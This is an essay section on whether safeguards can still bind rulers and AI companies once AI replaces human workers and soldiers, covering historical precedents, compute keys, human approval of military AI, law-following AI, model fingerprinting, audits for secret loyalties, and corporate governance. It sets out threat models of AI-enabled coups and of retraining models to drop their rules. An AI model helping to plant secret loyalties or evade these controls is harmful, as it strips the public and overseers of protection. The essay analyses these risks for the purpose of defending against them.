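After the Civil War, the US Army registered Black men to vote in most of the defeated southern states. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred every state from denying anyone the vote because of race. In the early 1870s federal troops and prosecutors broke up the first Ku Klux Klan.

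Federal protection then ended in stages. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of men who had taken part in a massacre of Black citizens in Colfax, Louisiana, which made similar prosecutions harder. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the soldiers guarding the last two Republican state governments in the South. A bill for federal supervision of elections failed in the Senate in 1891, and three years later Congress repealed much of what remained of the enforcement laws.

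Violence and fraud kept many Black men from voting, but others continued to vote through the 1880s, partly because some white factions wanted their support. Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a literacy test in 1890, and other states followed. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. The Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's rules in 1898. The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution, but Congress did not enforce it effectively across the South until 1965.

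Southern landowners depended on Black labour throughout, but they kept it cheap with debt, vagrancy laws and violence, so being needed gave Black workers little protection. Black workers lost their outside enforcer, the federal government. It could still have sent marshals or soldiers, but Northern Republicans had learned that they could win national elections without Black voters in the South.

### Four questions to ask about any safeguard

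These reversals suggest a test for anything that is supposed to keep a deal in force:

1. Who can break it, and how many of them have to agree?
2. Who would notice?
3. Who could still impose a cost, and would they want to?
4. Does that cost depend on human labour or obedience?

In Russia the tsar could break the deal alone. Everyone noticed when he did, but the people who had forced him to make it could no longer stop the trains or count on soldiers to mutiny. In the South everyone also noticed, but the federal government, which had the means to respond, no longer wanted to. For AI, the last question, whether anyone can and will respond, matters most. A safeguard that works only because soldiers might refuse orders or workers might strike will stop working once AI replaces them, so it can't make up for the leverage they lose.

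| Safeguard | Who could break it | What would make breaking it costly | Does the cost depend on human labour or obedience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rights | Rulers who can ignore courts | Officials and soldiers who obey the courts | Almost entirely |
| Public claims on AI income | Legislatures and company owners | Lawsuits and angry voters | Mostly |
| Computing power held by citizens | Chipmakers and data centre operators | Loss of computing power | Little, while the locks hold |
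| Human roles in the chain of command | Whoever appoints the officers | Officers who refuse | Entirely |
| AI that obeys the law | Whoever can retrain or replace it | Machines that refuse | Little, while the training holds |
| Outside inspection | Whoever grants the inspectors access | Action by people who read the findings | It depends on who acts |

### Constitutional rights and public funds

A constitution makes a deal harder to break by increasing the number of people who must agree to change it. Amending the American one takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states. A constitution also makes violations easier to see. If it fixes the date of an election, everyone learns on the same day that the government has cancelled it, which helps people respond together.

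Courts have no troops, and South Korea's Constitutional Court could remove President Yoon only because officials accepted its ruling. If machines did the officials' work, a ruling would take effect only if the people who controlled the machines instructed them to carry it out.

A public fund that owns part of the AI industry could give people an income without a new vote on taxes each year, but Alaska's experience shows that politicians can still cut the payments. Since 1976 the state's constitution has protected a fund that saves some of its oil income, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each person got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protected the fund but not the payment. People who had lost the vote could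 not punish the politicians responsible at an election, as Alaskans could.

Shares are harder to take away than payments, but they give the public a say only if they carry enough votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share owned by its seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so a public fund that bought every other voting share could still be outvoted.

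### Computing power that people could withhold

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes sharing out control of computing power as well as money, to give citizens leverage like that of today's workers. Each person would get a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, and only that person could activate the portion or lease it out. The paper sketches the idea in only a few lines.

The bargaining formula used earlier shows what the keys might be worth. Suppose output is proportional to computing power, the country has 100 units of it, and citizens hold the keys to 40. The economy produces T = 100 with everyone's cooperation and d = 60 without the citizens. If the citizens act together, they get (T − d)/2, or 20.

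Suppose the controllers keep building data centres that need no keys, and double their own 60 units three times. Total output rises to 520, of which the controllers could produce 480 alone. The citizens still get 20, but this is now about 4% of output instead of 20%. To keep their share, the citizens would need keys to 40% of every new data centre. A law could require this, but somebody would have to check for data centres built in secret.

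A key's big advantage over a job is that a better machine doesn't make it useless. It is also easier to withhold, since the owner loses some rent but doesn't risk a career.

The scheme could fail in several ways:

- The company that designs the chips could include a way round the locks.
- People who need cash could lease their keys to the same few companies for years at a time, and then have nothing to withhold.
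- A ruler with automated police could threaten people until they activated their keys.

Short leases would help with the second problem. The third is harder, because it means the keys protect people only if something else protects them from the police. Keys are still the most promising of these safeguards for replacing economic leverage, although nobody has shown they would work on a national scale.

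### Human approval of orders

Governments could also preserve enforcers' leverage. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends that no single person control enough military AI to seize power. It describes two ways to do this. Each junior officer could command a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Or a large group of machines could act together only if several senior people approved the order, possibly with a court able to veto it.

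In a hypothetical case, an illegal order needs approval from five officers, each with a 20% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five agree is about 0.03%. If only three of the five have to agree, it is about 6%. But if the ruler can replace anyone who refuses, he will eventually get the approvals, however many the rules require. Only two officials refused Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor before a third carried it out. Who appoints the officers, and how quickly they can be replaced, therefore matters more than how many there are.

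Approval can also become a formality. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that commanders trying to keep up with AI may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". It suggests insisting on human approval for severe or escalatory attacks and worrying less about it for every minor engagement. Any use of force against a country's own citizens would be an obvious addition to the list of actions that need approval.

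Forethought suggests an emergency off-switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgment. The switch could stop a coup already under way, but plotters who seized it could also use it to disable forces defending the government, so no one person should control it.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. They contrasted these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. If a power-sharing deal were part of the law, law-following AI agents could refuse to help a ruler break it, as the soldiers they replaced might have.

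*Superintelligence Strategy* similarly argues that AI agents should owe a duty of care to the public as well as loyalty to the people they work for. Forethought applies this idea to coups and wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or build secret loyalties into AI systems. Developers would put these rules in a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and independent groups would try to make the model break them.

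In one respect, such systems could be more reliable than an army. In the earlier example of the ten commanders, most refused only if enough others did. If the training works, ten copies of one model would all refuse, regardless of what the others did. But a single act of sabotage that undid the training could make all ten obey. Forethought therefore wants armies to buy their AI from several suppliers whose systems don't all come from the same developer.

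#### When the law is unclear or unjust

An AI system that follows the law must determine what the law is during a crisis, when two sides may both claim to be the legal government. In South Korea, many soldiers held back on the night President Yoon declared martial law, four months before the Constitutional Court removed him. An AI system that treated a president's decree as valid until a court ruled otherwise might have cleared the parliament that night.

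A law-following AI system also offers no protection against controllers who can change the law, since they can take back a deal legally. In Mississippi in 1900, an AI registrar that obeyed the law as the courts interpreted it would have applied the literacy test.

Forethought also suggests a simpler rule: fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. This requires much less legal judgment, but a machine would still have to recognise who was a citizen, and the army would have to keep enough human soldiers to make the rule workable. Saving money on soldiers would give a government a publicly acceptable reason to drop the rule.

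#### Who can retrain it

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, may be enough to change a model's behaviour, whereas changing a soldier's conscience can take years of propaganda. Forethought points out that AI companies' technical staff fine-tune models all the time for ordinary research, and that any round could produce a model that ignores the original rules. It says more research is needed on how to prevent this.

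Forethought recommends several precautions in the meantime:

- Companies should split development between teams, so that nobody controls every stage of it.
- More than one person should review all the code.
- Companies should require several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, or avoid making such models at all.
- They should take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a number calculated from its internal settings, and store it in several places.

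If anyone alters the model, its fingerprint no longer matches. But a match shows only that the model hasn't changed since the company took the fingerprint, not that it was loyal to the law to begin with. A ruler could also switch to a different model.

Senior executives are the hardest people to guard against, because they can demand special access or dismiss the security staff who deny it. Forethought wants separate human teams to control different stages of development even after AI could do all the work. Law-following AI would therefore still depend on people. The machines could refuse illegal orders without any human needing courage, but the people protecting their training would need it. Those people would be a few teams of specialists, whom a chief executive can choose carefully, rather than a whole army.

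While AI suppliers compete, a government seems able to avoid one supplier's restrictions by switching to another. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, two rivals were reportedly negotiating to accept them. Forethought argues that restrictions in a supplier's terms of service would be difficult to remove because a government can't change them on its own, but this seems too optimistic if the government can switch. A law that bound every supplier would be much stronger than one company's contract.

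Even safeguards that a determined leader could remove may help. Forethought expects many people to consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arises. A leader who would first have to retrain a model, replace several teams and explain the changes to auditors might never try to seize power.

### Outside inspection

Inspectors can find out whether the other safeguards are still in place. Forethought wants them to look for secret loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code and records behind it. It cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but one that could only use the model as an ordinary customer would did not. Inspectors with only a customer's access may therefore give false reassurance.

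Inspectors can also have reasons not to look too closely. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Inspectors of AI companies might also need AI to understand what they are inspecting. If only one developer had a good enough system, inspectors would have to rely on that system to check the company that made it.

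An inspection constrains the controllers only if somebody acts on its findings. Forethought proposes sharing findings with legislators from all the major parties, among others. This would be useful because an opposition party has a selfish reason to prevent a coup, whereas Northern Republicans had lost their reason to protect Black voters. It would help only as long as the legislature could still enforce its decisions.

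### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

1. controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
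2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which hears from both.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

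The companies agreed on dates in December. The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

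Any company can break this agreement on its own. The auditor would probably notice, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so the public might not find out. The president could choose to criticise a company that broke its promise or refuse to buy from it. Nobody else has a clear way to enforce the agreement, and nothing in it restrains the government's own use of AI.

Trump's comparison with a constitution is therefore poor, because the accord is a promise among controllers and gives the public no say. It could still be a useful start. Once companies have auditors and written standards, a legislature could more easily make them compulsory, and require auditors to publish their findings and also check for secret loyalties. The best time to do this is while legislators still have some leverage over the companies.

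### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has gone further by giving away part of the control over its board. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to help it balance profit against the public good. According to Anthropic's filing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it has no vote on most other shareholder matters. The founders use their special share to decide those matters and choose the remaining directors.

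This is power sharing in the strict sense, since a board majority can dismiss a chief executive. It also has no expiry date, unlike the union contracts described earlier. But its terms allow amendments, so how long it lasts depends on who has to approve an amendment.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. Other deals could copy this feature, which makes a promise harder to break as the temptation to break it grows.

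*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust's powers could change without the trustees' agreement. It also argued that those entitled to enforce the trust's terms included the company and some of its long-standing shareholders, the same parties the trust is meant to restrain.

Anthropic adopted a new structure when it sold shares to the public in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If so, the employees are an important check, because founders who wanted to weaken the trust would have to persuade them. The employees get a special class of stock that lets them vote on a limited set of matters.

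That check will weaken if AI replaces most of the employees, because the founders would have fewer people to persuade. The public, which the trust is meant to benefit, has no vote. Requiring an outside body's consent to any change would make the trust harder to weaken. OpenAI faced a similar requirement in 2025, when it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure.

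Automation could also weaken the trust without any amendment. OpenAI's staff undid Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. At a company where AI did nearly all the work, a dismissal would matter only if the AI systems stopped taking orders from the former chief executive and took them from the successor. To make that more likely, Anthropic could train its models to follow the board's lawful decisions over any executive's, and let inspectors chosen by the trust check that they do.
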